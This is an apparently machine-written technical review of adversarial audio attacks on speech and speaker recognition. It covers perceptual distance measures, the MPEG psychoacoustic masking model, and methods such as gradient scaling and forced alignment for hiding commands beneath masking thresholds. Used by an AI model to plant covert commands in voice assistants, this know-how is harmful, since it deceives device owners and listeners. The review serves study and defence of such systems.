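# Perceptual constraints on adversarial audio: MFCC similarity, psychoacoustic masking and what listeners hear

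## What counts as an imperceptible attack on an audio system?

Adversarial audio is sound altered so that a machine misinterprets it while a person listening notices nothing. The attacker starts with an ordinary recording, x, and adds a usually much quieter signal, the perturbation δ. The sum, x + δ, is the adversarial example. A listener may hear a few seconds of a Bach cello suite with some fuzz on it, while a speech recogniser transcribes it as "open the door". The field took its methods from research on images, where tiny changes to pixels can make a classifier mistake one object for another. It also adopted the habit of using simple formulas to measure how small a change is. These formulas are poor measures of what people hear, and much of the later work on audio attacks is an attempt to find better ones.

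### What the machine receives and returns

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, each giving the pressure of the sound wave at one instant. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes an early attack on speech recognition. The recordings it used have 16,000 samples per second, each a 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767. The perturbation is another list of numbers, the same length as the recording. An attacker who can edit the file can change each sample separately.

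Most recognisers transform this list before using it. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), describes the usual steps. The system cuts the signal into short overlapping frames, typically 20 milliseconds long, and applies a Fourier transform to each, which gives the strength and phase of every frequency in that frame. The output of this short-time Fourier transform (STFT) is a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. Many systems then condense each frame into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a short description of the smoothed spectrum.

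An automatic speech recognition (ASR) model takes in these features and outputs, for every frame, a probability for each character. A decoder then turns the probabilities into text. For a recording of "lock", the frame-by-frame output might be "llo-ockk" or "ll-ok-kk", and the decoder has to recover the word from such strings. A speaker identification model takes in the same kind of features but has no decoder, and it outputs a probability for each known speaker. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, distinguish speaker identification from speaker verification, where the user also claims an identity and the system answers yes or no.

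### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong output, such as a chosen sentence or speaker. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. The difference is large for transcription. Carlini and Wagner point out that making a recogniser misspell one word does little for an adversary, and they count an attack as successful only if the transcript matches the target phrase exactly.

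In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if any one sample of the audio changed slightly. This is possible with open-source recognisers such as DeepSpeech and Kaldi. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows only what the system is for and can only send it audio and read the answers, as an outsider attacking Alexa or Siri would. With enough queries, an outsider can estimate the gradients, but every query costs money and risks detection. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows some of the system's components but not others.

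An attacker can build an adversarial example on an open model and then try it on a closed one. When Abdullah and colleagues tested this with gradient-based attacks in 2020, it almost never worked, even between two copies of a system with the same architecture, training data, settings and initial random seed. A very quiet perturbation that fooled a white-box model was therefore weak evidence of danger to a commercial product of that period. The route into the system also matters, because a file passed directly to the system preserves every sample of δ, whereas a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone all distort it.

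### The optimisation problem

Nearly all gradient-based attacks solve some version of the following problem, in which the attacker searches for the δ that minimises

ℓ(f(x + δ), t) + c · D(x, x + δ)

Here f is the model and t is the output the attacker wants. The loss ℓ falls as the model's output approaches t, D is a distance between the original and altered recordings, and the constant c sets the relative weight of the two. A common variant minimises the loss alone under a hard limit, D(x, x + δ) ≤ ε. For an untargeted attack, the correct output replaces t and the loss changes sign, so the search pushes the model's output away from the correct one. The attacker starts with a small or zero δ, computes the gradient of the whole expression, changes every sample slightly to lower the expression's value, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

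D is the only part of the problem that can represent human hearing. If D doesn't measure some kind of audible damage, the search can put all of its changes there without penalty.

### The early distances

Four measures dominated the first years of this research.

- The max-norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single sample.
- The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two recordings.
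- The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = 10 · log₁₀(Pₓ / P_δ), compares the average power of the original with that of the perturbation, power being the mean of the squared samples. A higher value means a quieter perturbation.
- Relative loudness, dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀ max |δᵢ| − 20 · log₁₀ max |xᵢ|, compares the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the original. A more negative value means a quieter perturbation.

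These measures express two ideas. SNR is the L2 norm adjusted for the level of the recording and put on a decibel scale, and relative loudness is the max-norm treated the same way. The adjustment is useful because a raw max-norm doesn't reflect how loudly the speaker talks. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences, gives the max-norm limits of earlier attacks as 100 for Carlini and Wagner and 400 for two later methods, and describes a limit of 500 as "fairly perceptible". On the 16-bit scale, 500 is about 1.5 per cent of the largest value a sample can take. The name "relative loudness" overstates what the formula measures, because loudness is a property of what people hear and the formula uses only two sample values.

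Carlini and Wagner used both ideas at once. They used the loss on which such recognisers train, which is the negative log of the target phrase's total probability over all the ways of spreading its characters across the frames. Minimising the max-norm directly made the search oscillate, so they minimised the squared L2 norm plus the loss while keeping relative loudness under a ceiling. They then lowered the ceiling and repeated the search until they could find no solution. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a recurrent neural network, using the first 100 test clips of the Common Voice speech collection and ten wrong target phrases for each clip. The attack succeeded every time. The table gives the distortion they reported and the equivalent ratio of peaks, calculated here from the formula above.

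| Experiment on DeepSpeech, 2018 | Relative loudness of δ | Peak of δ as a share of the peak of x |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen phrase | −31 dB (mean) | 2.8% |
| The same with a refined loss, simple decoder only | −38 dB (mean) | 1.3% |
| Classical music to a chosen phrase | −20 dB (mean) | 10% |
| Text at 50 characters per second, the model's maximum | −18 dB (mean) | 13% |
| Speech to an empty transcript | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

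The distortion varied widely around the average. For ordinary speech the 95 per cent interval ran from −15 to −45 dB, and at −15 dB the peak of the perturbation is nearly a fifth of the peak of the voice. Making the examples survive a little added noise raised the distortion by about 10 dB, and making them survive MP3 compression raised it by about 15 dB. None of the examples worked after playback through the air. These results are for one speech recogniser of the late 2010s, and the decibel figures do not apply to the speech models of 2026.

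Carlini and Wagner compared a perturbation at −31 dB to the background noise of a quiet room while a person is talking. They invited readers to listen to the files but reported no listening test. They conceded that the metric might be imperfect, but added that a small enough perturbation will be imperceptible whatever the metric. That is true, but it would be true of any measure that shrinks with δ, and it does not establish how small the perturbation must be.

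### Why equal numbers can sound different

Relative loudness depends on a single peak. A one-sample click and a one-second buzz that alternates between the click's height and its negative therefore have the same relative loudness, even though the buzz has 16,000 times the energy, a difference of 42 dB in SNR.

SNR handles that case but fails on others, because it averages over the whole clip. If a speaker pauses mid-sentence, a faint hiss in the pause stands out against the silence, while the same hiss under a loud vowel may be inaudible, yet the SNR is the same. SNR also doesn't depend on how the noise is distributed across frequencies. A signal's total energy is the same whether summed over samples or over frequencies (Parseval's theorem), so an attacker can move energy from one part of the spectrum to another without changing the L2 norm or the SNR. This can determine whether a listener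 hears the noise, because hearing is more sensitive at some frequencies than at others, and a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it, an effect known as masking.

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, tested the conventional measures with 18 listeners and concluded that the measures do not reliably indicate what people perceive. Earlier papers on speech had treated a relative loudness below −32 dB as acceptable. On the companion web page, which has the same title, Vadillo and Santana present clips around that level and describe the perturbations as easily detectable. However, each perturbation was a fixed signal that had to work on every recording of a given spoken command. They had first tried perturbations tailored to single recordings, but found them "undoubtedly imperceptible" and moved on to this harder case. Their result therefore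 counts against −32 dB as a safe threshold, but does not show that quiet attacks are always audible.

A listening experiment on music also suggests that SNR is a poor measure of audibility. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) played each of six adversarial clips to 25 people. One clip had an SNR of 0.2 dB, so the perturbation had about 95 per cent of the power of the music, and 12 people reported something abnormal. Another had an SNR of 13.4 dB, so the perturbation had less than a twentieth of the music's power, and 11 people reported something abnormal. The clips used different music and target phrases, and 25 is a small group, so the result doesn't establish a general rule, but a measure of audibility should have shown less difference between these two clips.

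Researchers have kept using these measures despite knowing their limits. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) used the max-norm, the L2 norm, SNR and PESQ (an algorithm that predicts how listeners would rate degraded telephone speech) while acknowledging that their relation to human hearing remained unknown. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) gave the poor fit between existing metrics and listeners' ratings as its motivation.

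### Four goals that papers often merge

"People don't notice" can mean several things, and a distance measure that suits one meaning may be useless for another.

In the strictest sense, an attack is imperceptible if a listener cannot tell the altered audio from the original even when comparing the two. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) pursues this goal and tests it by direct comparison. The version built to survive simulated playback in a room fell short, as listeners judged it different from the clean recording 71 per cent of the time.

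An inconspicuous attack only has to go unnoticed by someone who hears the altered audio without the original to compare it with. When Yakura and Sakuma tested this, between 32 and 56 per cent of listeners noticed something abnormal, depending on the clip, but none heard the hidden phrase. These results support their conclusion that the examples are "almost unnoticeable" much better for the phrase than for the noise.

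Some of those listeners attributed the noise to compression or a bad Skype connection, which suggests a third goal for an attack, to pass as ordinary noise. The listener may hear the perturbation, provided that it sounds like something the channel could have produced. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, argue that this is all an attacker needs. They briefly trained 119 online listeners to spot abnormal samples. The listeners rated one clearly audible attack on a speaker identification system "normal" about five percentage points more often than genuine but noisy speech, though less often than genuine speech picked at random. They rated a command hidden in a song abnormal 93.7 per cent of the time, since a song is out of place where a customer should be speaking.

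Travers and colleagues go further and argue that imperceptibility is impossible to verify, because a proof would have to cover every listener, headphone, volume setting and background noise. The objection is sound against a claim about all possible listeners. But a controlled comparison can still refute such a claim, or support it under the test conditions, and that is enough to rank one attack against another.

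The fourth goal is to keep people from understanding the command, even though they can hear the sound. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) garbled the phrase "OK Google" so that phones recognised it in 95 per cent of trials and people in 22 per cent, although 94 per cent of people still made out a garbled "call 911". This kind of attack has no harmless original that the result must resemble, so the distance between x and x + δ does not apply. The device's owner can also hear the noise and grow suspicious, as *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) objects.

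Surveys tend not to keep these distinctions clear. Abdullah and colleagues sort attack audio into "inaudible", "noise" and "clean", and they class CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in pop songs, as "clean". Yakura and Sakuma report that in CommanderSong's listening test only 2.2 per cent of participants realised that the lyrics had changed, but about 65 per cent noticed abnormal noise. Lan and colleagues put perturbations that rely on masking in the same "inaudible" class as commands sent by ultrasound. Ultrasonic commands, such as those of *DolphinAtack* (2017), instead exploit the microphone, whose nonlinearity turns a signal too high for humans to hear into an ordinary voice command inside the device. They do not rely on similarity to any original recording.

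## How does a psychoacoustic model estimate what a listener can hear?

A psychoacoustic model estimates, for every short frame and every frequency in a clip, the level below which a listener will not hear an added sound. An SNR, by contrast, is one number for the whole clip. Engineers built psychoacoustic models for compression. An MP3 encoder saves space by storing the sound coarsely, which adds noise, and it uses the model to put that noise where people are unlikely to notice it. An attacker can use the same model to decide where to put a perturbation.

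Attacks usually use a psychoacoustic model from MPEG-1, an audio and video standard of the early 1990s. The committee draft of the standard (MPEG, 1991) describes two such models in an "informative" annex, so they are guidance for people who build encoders and not a binding part of the format. In *Audio Watermark*, Lin and Abdulla (2015) compared both models for hiding copyright marks in music and chose Model 1 because it needed less computing time for the same minimum threshold. The formulas in this section are a simplified version of Model 1.

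### What the ear misses

Acousticians give the strength of a sound in decibels of sound pressure level, where 0 dB is a reference pressure of 20 micropascals, close to the faintest tone a person can detect, and 140 dB is painful. The threshold in quiet is the lowest level at which a listener detects a pure tone when nothing else is playing. It varies a great deal with frequency. A common approximation, with f in kilohertz, is

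ATH(f) = 3.64 · f^(−0.8) − 6.5 · exp(−0.6 · (f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 · f⁴

This gives a hearing threshold of about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1 kHz, −5 dB at 3.5 kHz and 11 dB at 10 kHz. A sound level that is easy to hear at 3.5 kHz can therefore be inaudible at 100 Hz.

When other sounds are playing, the threshold depends on how the ear separates frequencies. Painter and Spanias explain in *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio*, a survey of compression methods, that sound entering the inner ear sets off a wave along a strip of tissue called the basilar membrane. Each frequency produces its largest movement at its own place on the strip, so the ear behaves like a row of overlapping filters. The width of one filter is called a critical band. Experimenters can measure it by widening a band of noise while holding its total level constant. Listeners report the same loudness until the noise is wider than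 one critical band, after which it sounds louder. Critical bands are about 100 Hz wide for frequencies up to 500 Hz, and about a fifth of the centre frequency above that.

The Bark scale counts frequency in critical bands. With f again in kilohertz,

b(f) = 13 · arctan(0.76 · f) + 3.5 · arctan((f / 7.5)²)

On the Bark scale, 1 kHz lies at 8.5 and 3.5 kHz at 16.5. A 100 Hz step up from 1 kHz covers 0.6 Bark, while the same step from 3.5 kHz covers less than 0.2. Painter and Spanias note that on a rival scale, derived from later measurements of the ear's filters, the filters keep narrowing below 500 Hz, whereas the Bark scale's critical bands stay the same width. If the rival scale is right, people separate low-pitched sounds better than a Bark-based model predicts.

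Simultaneous masking follows from this anatomy. A strong sound moves its part of the membrane so much that the ear cannot detect a weaker sound at the same place. The effect spreads into neighbouring critical bands, further up in frequency than down, because the wave enters at the membrane's high-frequency end. A low tone therefore disturbs the high-frequency places before it reaches its own place, and it dies out quickly after that.

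Masking also extends in time. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) explain in *DOMPTEUR* that after a loud sound stops, the auditory system needs time to recover before it can detect a quiet one. A loud sound can also hide a quiet one that came just before it, though much more weakly. Painter and Spanias say that masking extends 50 to 300 milliseconds after the loud sound and only 1 to 2 milliseconds before it. But Xu, Zhu and Yang (2022), in *Disappeared Command*, an attack that hides commands under music, give 100 to 200 milliseconds after and 20 before. The 20 looks high, since Painter and Spanias cite a study in which the threshold just 2 milliseconds before a loud sound was 25 dB lower than during it. They also say that the literature has no agreed figure.

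### From a recording to a threshold

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* gives the whole six-step calculation in an appendix, and Xu and colleagues reuse it.

1. **Take the spectrum.** The program computes an STFT with frames of N = 2,048 samples, starting a new one every 512 samples. At 16,000 samples per second a frame lasts 128 milliseconds. A smooth curve (a Hann window) fades each frame in and out. The result is a value s(k) for each frequency bin k, with the bins 7.8 Hz apart.

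2. **Convert to power in decibels.** p(k) = 10 · log₁₀ |s(k) / N|².

3. **Normalise.** p̄(k) = 96 − max p + p(k). The samples in a file have no physical unit, so this step assigns one by placing the strongest component at 96 dB, roughly the range of 16-bit audio. The perturbation's spectrum receives the same shift, which puts the two on one scale.

4. **Find the maskers.** A bin counts as a masker if it is a local peak, lies at or above the threshold in quiet, and is the strongest bin within 0.5 Bark. The program adds the power of its two neighbours to obtain the masker's level, P.

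5. **Spread each masker.** For a masker at Bark position m, the threshold it produces at position b is T(b) = P − 6.025 − 0.275 · m + S. The last term is the spreading function, which has two slopes:
   - below the masker, S = 27 · (b − m);
   - above the masker, S = (−27 + 0.37 · max(P − 40, 0)) · (b − m).

6. **Add everything up.** θ = 10 · log₁₀ (10^(ATH/10) + Σ 10^(T/10)), where the sum runs over all maskers in the frame.

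Below the masker, b − m is negative, so the threshold falls by 27 dB for each Bark away from the masker. Above it, the threshold also falls by 27 dB per Bark for a masker of 40 dB or less, but falls more gradually as the masker gets louder, which reflects the fact that the ear separates frequencies less sharply at high levels. Step 6 adds powers, so two maskers that contribute equally at some frequency make the threshold there 3 dB higher than either would alone.

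The standard's own calculation differs in ways that matter for attacks. It uses far shorter frames of 512 samples, or about 12 milliseconds for CD-quality sound, and it continues after step 6. Jackson, Yates and Li, in *Perceptually masked audio sub channels and applications*, use a version that ends with one minimum threshold for each of 32 equal-width slices of the spectrum, so the most sensitive frequency in a slice sets the limit for the whole slice.

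Encoders use the psychoacoustic model to limit the noise energy in a whole critical band, which is closer to what the ear responds to than the energy in a single frequency bin. The published attack formula sets a weaker requirement because it compares the perturbation with the threshold one bin at a time. A critical band near 1 kHz holds about twenty bins of 7.8 Hz, so a perturbation with the same level in all of them has more than ten times as much power in the band as in any single bin. It can therefore pass the test in every bin and still add more noise than an encoder would allow.

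### Two tones with the same SNR

Suppose the original sound is a 70 dB tone at 1 kHz and the perturbation is a 40 dB tone. (These are levels at the listener's ear, so step 3 is unnecessary.) The SNR is 30 dB whatever the perturbation's frequency. In the first case, the perturbation is at 1.1 kHz, 0.617 Bark above the masker.

The fixed offset is −6.025 − 0.275 · 8.51 = −8.4 dB. The upper slope for a 70 dB masker is −27 + 0.37 · 30 = −15.9 dB per Bark, so the spreading term is −15.9 · 0.617 = −9.8 dB. The masking threshold is 70 − 8.4 − 9.8 = 51.8 dB. The threshold in quiet at this frequency is 3 dB and adds almost nothing. At 40 dB, the second tone is nearly 12 dB too quiet to hear.

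At 3.5 kHz the masker is 8 Bark away, and its contribution is so small that only the threshold in quiet remains.

| Frequency of the 40 dB tone | Threshold in quiet | Threshold with the masker playing | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 kHz | 3.8 dB | 43.8 dB | inaudible, by 3.8 dB |
| 1.1 kHz | 3.0 dB | 51.8 dB | inaudible, by 11.8 dB |
| 3.5 kHz | −4.9 dB | −4.9 dB | audible, by 44.9 dB |

Masking is asymmetric, as the row for 0.9 kHz shows. A tone 100 Hz below the masker receives 8 dB less masking than one 100 Hz above it.

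Two pure tones make the arithmetic easy, but the calculation doesn't account for the beats that occur when tones are close in frequency. Xu and colleagues illustrate masking with a 50 dB tone at 840 Hz that hides a 32 dB tone at 850 Hz, and the formulas also predict that the second tone is masked. But the combined level of the two tones rises and falls by about 2 dB ten times a second, so a listener might hear the first tone flutter without ever picking out the second.

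### Why noise masks better than a tone

The offset in step 5 depends on whether the masker is noise or a tone. Painter and Spanias report two experiments that show how large the difference can be. In one, a narrow band of noise at 80 dB, centred on 410 Hz, just hid a 76 dB tone at the same frequency, a margin of 4 dB. In the other, an 80 dB tone at 1 kHz hid a surrounding band of noise only when the noise was at 56 dB or lower, a margin of at least 24 dB.

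Noise masks added sound better than a tone does, possibly because listeners are less certain how loud the noise is. The level of noise already fluctuates, so listeners can mistake a small addition for another fluctuation. A steady tone has a constant level, and even a little added noise makes it sound rough. The patent *Tonality for perceptual audio compression based on loudness uncertainty* builds on this idea and determines how tone-like a signal is by measuring how much its level varies over time.

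Model 1 separates tonal maskers from noise maskers before spreading them. A peak at least 7 dB above the surrounding bins counts as tonal. The model then pools the remaining energy in each critical band into one noise masker. The offset for tonal maskers is the one in step 5. A lecture slide, ISIP's *Noise-Masking Tone*, gives the offset for noise maskers as −2.025 − 0.17 · m, although its text reverses their roles and describes a tone masking noise. At 1 kHz, the offsets are 8.4 dB for a tone and 3.5 dB for noise.

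The 2019 attack skips the sorting and treats every masker as a tone to make sure the threshold is low enough. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) restore the distinction between tonal and noisy maskers. This raises the threshold around noisy sounds, so the attacker can add a louder perturbation there and still stay below it.

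Treating everything as a tone is the cautious choice within the model, by about 5 dB at 1 kHz, but it is not cautious enough to match the experiments. In studies of tones masking noise, the noise had to be between 21 and 28 dB below the tone to go unheard, whereas the model's tonal rule requires a margin of only 8.4 dB. Painter and Spanias point out that an older rule uses a larger margin, 14.5 dB plus the number of the critical band, which is about 23 dB at 1 kHz and fits the experiments well. A hiss 15 dB below a steady whistle in the same critical band would be inaudible according to the model, but the experiments indicate that people would hear it.

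This matters for speech because vowels consist largely of tone-like harmonics, while an adversarial perturbation usually sounds like noise. Painter and Spanias also cite work by Hall suggesting that tones and noise mask differently because they differ in bandwidth. If so, models that compare only energies may be valid only when the masker is at least as wide in frequency as the sound it masks. A perturbation wider than the harmonics meant to mask it does not meet this condition.

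### Loudness at playback

An audio file doesn't specify how loudly it will be played, so the normalisation in step 3 assumes that the strongest component will reach the ear at 96 dB. Most people listen to speech at far lower levels, and the upper slope of masking depends on level, so this assumption affects the computed threshold.

This example again uses a masker at 1 kHz and a point two Bark above it, at about 1.35 kHz. The table compares the assumed level with playback at 65 dB, roughly the level of conversation.

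| | Masker at 96 dB | Masker at 65 dB |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in threshold per Bark above the masker | 6.3 dB | 17.8 dB |
| Threshold two Bark above | 75.1 dB | 21.1 dB |
| Distance below the masker | 20.9 dB | 43.9 dB |

An attacker who relies on the first column may place a component of the perturbation at 75 dB on the file's scale, 21 dB below the masker. Turning the volume down by 31 dB lowers both sounds equally, so at the ear the masker is at 65 dB and the perturbation at 44 dB. The threshold at the perturbation's frequency is now 21 dB, so the perturbation is 23 dB above it and, if the model is right, clearly audible. Turning a recording down can expose a hidden sound because a softer masker covers a narrower range of frequencies.

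The error is 0.37 dB per decibel of volume for each Bark above the masker, as long as the masker stays above 40 dB. It is zero at the masker's frequency and below, where the formula's slope is the same at every level.

The threshold in quiet has the opposite effect, hiding more of the perturbation as the volume falls. If a component at 3.5 kHz, far from any masker, has a level of 20 dB on the file's scale, then at the assumed volume it is 25 dB above the threshold in quiet and people should hear it. With the volume 31 dB lower, it plays at −11 dB, which even people with good hearing can't detect. Compression engineers rely on this second effect. They usually set the scale so that the smallest possible signal plays near 0 dB, which Painter and Spanias describe as conservative for quiet and moderate listening. That holds for sounds hidden only by the threshold in quiet, but a sound hidden by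 the upward spread of a loud masker is masked less as the volume falls.

Some models use a spreading function that doesn't depend on the masker's level. A second slide, ISIP's *Tone-Masking Noise*, gives one, and Painter and Spanias describe the same shape as common in coding. Its slopes are about 25 dB per Bark below the masker and 10 above. Two Bark above the masker, it has fallen by 12.3 dB, whatever the masker's level. The level-dependent two-slope function falls by almost the same amount for a 96 dB masker, but by 35.5 dB for a 65 dB masker. A fixed function of this shape therefore gives quieter maskers the wide spread of very loud ones.

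The reference for the 96 dB also affects the estimate. Model 1, as Painter and Spanias describe it, adds a fixed constant, so a quiet recording stays quiet on the model's scale. The attack formula raises the strongest component to 96 dB whatever its original level, so a whispered sentence is assigned the same masking as a shouted one. As printed, the formula takes the maximum over the frequencies of a single frame, which would raise even faint room noise in a pause to 96 dB and treat it as masking as much as a shout. Taking the maximum over the whole recording avoids this.

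### Which sounds and which listeners

The psychoacoustic data behind the model come from simple, steady sounds such as pure tones and narrow bands of noise, mostly with one masker at a time. Speech contains many components at once, and they change within milliseconds. The threshold in quiet has the same limitation, because it describes pure tones, but coding noise and most adversarial perturbations spread over many frequencies at once.

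The model is particularly weak on timing, and its six steps contain no temporal masking. The ear stays less sensitive for a tenth of a second or more after a loud syllable, so leaving this effect out makes the estimate cautious. The length of the frames can cause the opposite error, because the calculation treats everything inside a frame as simultaneous. If a word starts abruptly near the end of a 128-millisecond frame, its threshold applies to the whole frame, including the near-silence before the word, but real masking reaches back only a few milliseconds. Overlap between frames helps, since the frames that end before the word have low thresholds of their own, but those frames fade at the edge and give little protection to the last stretch before the word. Compression engineers call the resulting burst of noise just ahead of a sharp sound pre-echo, and they switch to shorter frames to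 control it.

Psychoacoustic models were originally built for audio encoders, whose noise is a by-product of rounding. An adversarial perturbation is optimised, and if the attacker includes the masking threshold in the optimisation, the search will tend to put energy where the threshold is highest, including places where the model sets it too high. An error that would rarely matter in encoding can therefore put most of the perturbation where people may hear it.

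Hearing also varies between listeners. The formula for the threshold in quiet describes, in Painter and Spanias's words, "a young listener with acute hearing", so an attacker who keeps a perturbation below that threshold is being conservative for most of the population. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that the range of frequencies people can hear shrinks with age. Hearing loss also raises the threshold in quiet. If a listener's threshold at 3.5 kHz is 50 dB higher than the formula's, it is 45 dB, and the 40 dB tone that was audible in the example above becomes inaudible. Damage to the inner ear can also broaden its filters, so that one sound masks more of its neighbours. A perturbation that a group of older listeners doesn't notice may therefore be obvious to a teenager.

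Masking has no comparable safety margin. Painter and Spanias describe a common account of masked hearing, in which a person detects a sound once its ratio to the masker within a critical band exceeds a value specific to that listener. When noise masks a tone, most studies find that the tone becomes inaudible at a level between 5 dB below the noise and 5 dB above it. The model replaces that 10 dB range with a single threshold for each frequency, so some people will hear a perturbation that is exactly at the threshold.

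In backward masking, a loud sound hides a quieter one that comes just before it. Studies of this effect disagree on much, but Painter and Spanias report general agreement that the amount of masking measured also depends significantly on how well trained the subjects are. Compression engineers aim to satisfy "golden ears", listeners who catch faults that most people miss. A threshold that holds for casual listeners may not hold for them, even with the same file at the same volume.

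## How do attacks keep a perturbation under the masking threshold?

An attacker needs to compute a recording's grid of masking thresholds only once, because the thresholds depend on the original recording and not on the perturbation δ. Keeping δ below these thresholds during the search is harder. Some attacks shrink the gradient in bins where δ is already close to the threshold, which changes the steps the search takes but not its objective. Others change the objective by adding a penalty to the loss for every bin where δ exceeds the threshold.

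### Carrying the gradient back to the sound

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) scaled the gradient in an attack on Kaldi. For each frame, the version they attacked passes the logarithm of the spectrum to a neural network, which outputs a probability for each of many states (small pieces of speech sounds).

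Some earlier attacks changed the features first and then looked for a sound that would produce them. Szurley and Kolter (2019) point out in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* that computing MFCCs discards information, which limits what such attacks can do. The Kaldi attack avoids this by treating feature extraction as extra layers at the front of the network. The chain rule then carries the gradient back to the individual samples, through four steps with simple derivatives:

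1. **Windowing.** The program multiplies sample n of a frame by a fixed value w(n), so the derivative is w(n).
2. **Fourier transform.** The value X(k) of each frequency bin is a weighted sum of the samples, so the derivative is the weight, e^(−i2πkn/N).
3. **Squared magnitude.** |X|² = Re(X)² + Im(X)², with derivatives 2·Re(X) and 2·Im(X).
4. **Logarithm.** The derivative of log |X|² with respect to |X|² is 1/|X|².

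Steps 3 and 4 together give a gradient of size 2/|X|, which is larger in quieter bins. A bin 40 dB below another has a hundredth of its magnitude, so the same sensitivity in the network produces a gradient 100 times as large there. An unconstrained search tends to change the quiet parts of the spectrum, where the original sound provides the least masking.

### Scaling the gradient

At every iteration, the attack measures how much room each bin has left. For frame j and bin k,

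D(j, k) = 20 · log₁₀ (|S(j, k) − M(j, k)| / max |S|)

Φ(j, k) = H(j, k) − D(j, k)

S is the original spectrum, M is the modified spectrum, H is the masking threshold, and D is the level of the perturbation. Φ = H − D is the room left below the threshold in decibels, and it is negative when the perturbation is over the threshold. The subtraction makes sense only if H and D share a scale. The printed formula for D puts the loudest bin of the recording at 0 dB, but hearing thresholds are sound pressure levels, so a program has to shift one of them before subtracting.

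The next step adds the threshold allowance, λ, a number of decibels by which the attacker is willing to exceed the threshold. Schönherr and colleagues introduced it because they found the thresholds tight, and they used 20 dB in much of their work. An allowance of 20 dB lets the perturbation have 100 times the power that the psychoacoustic model considers inaudible. The program then sets any negative value of Φ + λ to zero and rescales the whole grid to run from 0 to 1:

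Φ* = max(Φ + λ, 0)

Φ̂ = (Φ* − min Φ*) / (max Φ* − min Φ*)

Finally, it multiplies the gradient in each bin by Φ̂. The table shows the result for three bins, A, B and C. In this example, the bin with the most room in the recording has 40 dB, and some other bin is more than 20 dB over the threshold, so the minimum of Φ* is zero for both allowances.

| Bin | Perturbation | Threshold | Room (Φ) | Factor with λ = 0 | Factor with λ = 20 dB |
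|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 dB | 52 dB | 7 dB | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| B | 30 dB | 25 dB | −5 dB | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 12 dB | 15 dB | 3 dB | 0.08 | 0.38 |

With no allowance, the search stops changing bin B and changes the other two bins slowly, but a 20 dB allowance lets it keep adding energy to bin B.

The factor for a bin also depends on the rest of the recording. If the most room in any bin were 100 dB instead of 40 dB, the factor for bin C with no allowance would fall from 0.08 to 0.03. A value as large as 100 dB is easy to reach, because the perturbation has almost no power in a bin that the search has hardly changed, and power near zero is a very low number of decibels.

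Schönherr and colleagues found that Φ̂ alone did not keep the perturbation under the thresholds where only very small changes were acceptable. They therefore multiplied the gradient by a second factor, Ĥ, the threshold grid rescaled to between 0 and 1. Ĥ stays fixed throughout the attack and favours bins with high thresholds, regardless of how close the perturbation already is to those thresholds.

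### Measuring what ends up over the threshold

To report how audible their perturbations were, Schönherr and colleagues used a measure called φ. The paper is inconsistent about its sign. Its equations define Φ as H − D, so positive values are room to spare, but the passage on φ adds up the positive values of Φ and describes them as the excess over the threshold. The intended measure is evidently the average excess,

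φ = average over all frames and bins of max(D − H, 0)

For bins A, B and C, this gives (0 + 5 + 0) / 3 = 1.7 dB. The literal reading gives (7 + 0 + 3) / 3 = 3.3 dB and would make a perturbation look more audible as it got quieter. The published results fit only the intended meaning, because φ is highest for the attack that ignores the thresholds.

### Choosing when each sound occurs

The loss in the Kaldi attack compares the network's output with a target state for every frame, so the attacker must decide when each sound of the target sentence occurs. The simplest choice is to divide the recording equally among the target's states. This can put a target vowel over silence, or a target "s" in the middle of a loud "o", which requires large changes to those frames.

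Kaldi's forced alignment algorithm finds a better timing. It normally takes a recording and its correct transcript and works out when each sound occurs. The attack instead gives it the original recording and the attacker's sentence, and it returns the timing at which that sentence best fits the existing sound. A target "s" might then coincide with a hiss that is already there, and frames that already resemble their target state need only a small change. The algorithm runs once, before the first iteration. If it finds no timing that fits, the attack uses equal division instead.

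With the same 20 dB allowance, forced alignment made the attack stronger, lowering the word error rate against the target from 64 to 36 per cent, and quieter, lowering φ from 7.0 to 5.5 dB. It works because many timings produce the same transcript, and the attacker only cares about the transcript. Attacks on some other systems don't need a separate alignment step. For example, the loss that Carlini and Wagner used on DeepSpeech already adds up the probability of the target phrase over all timings.

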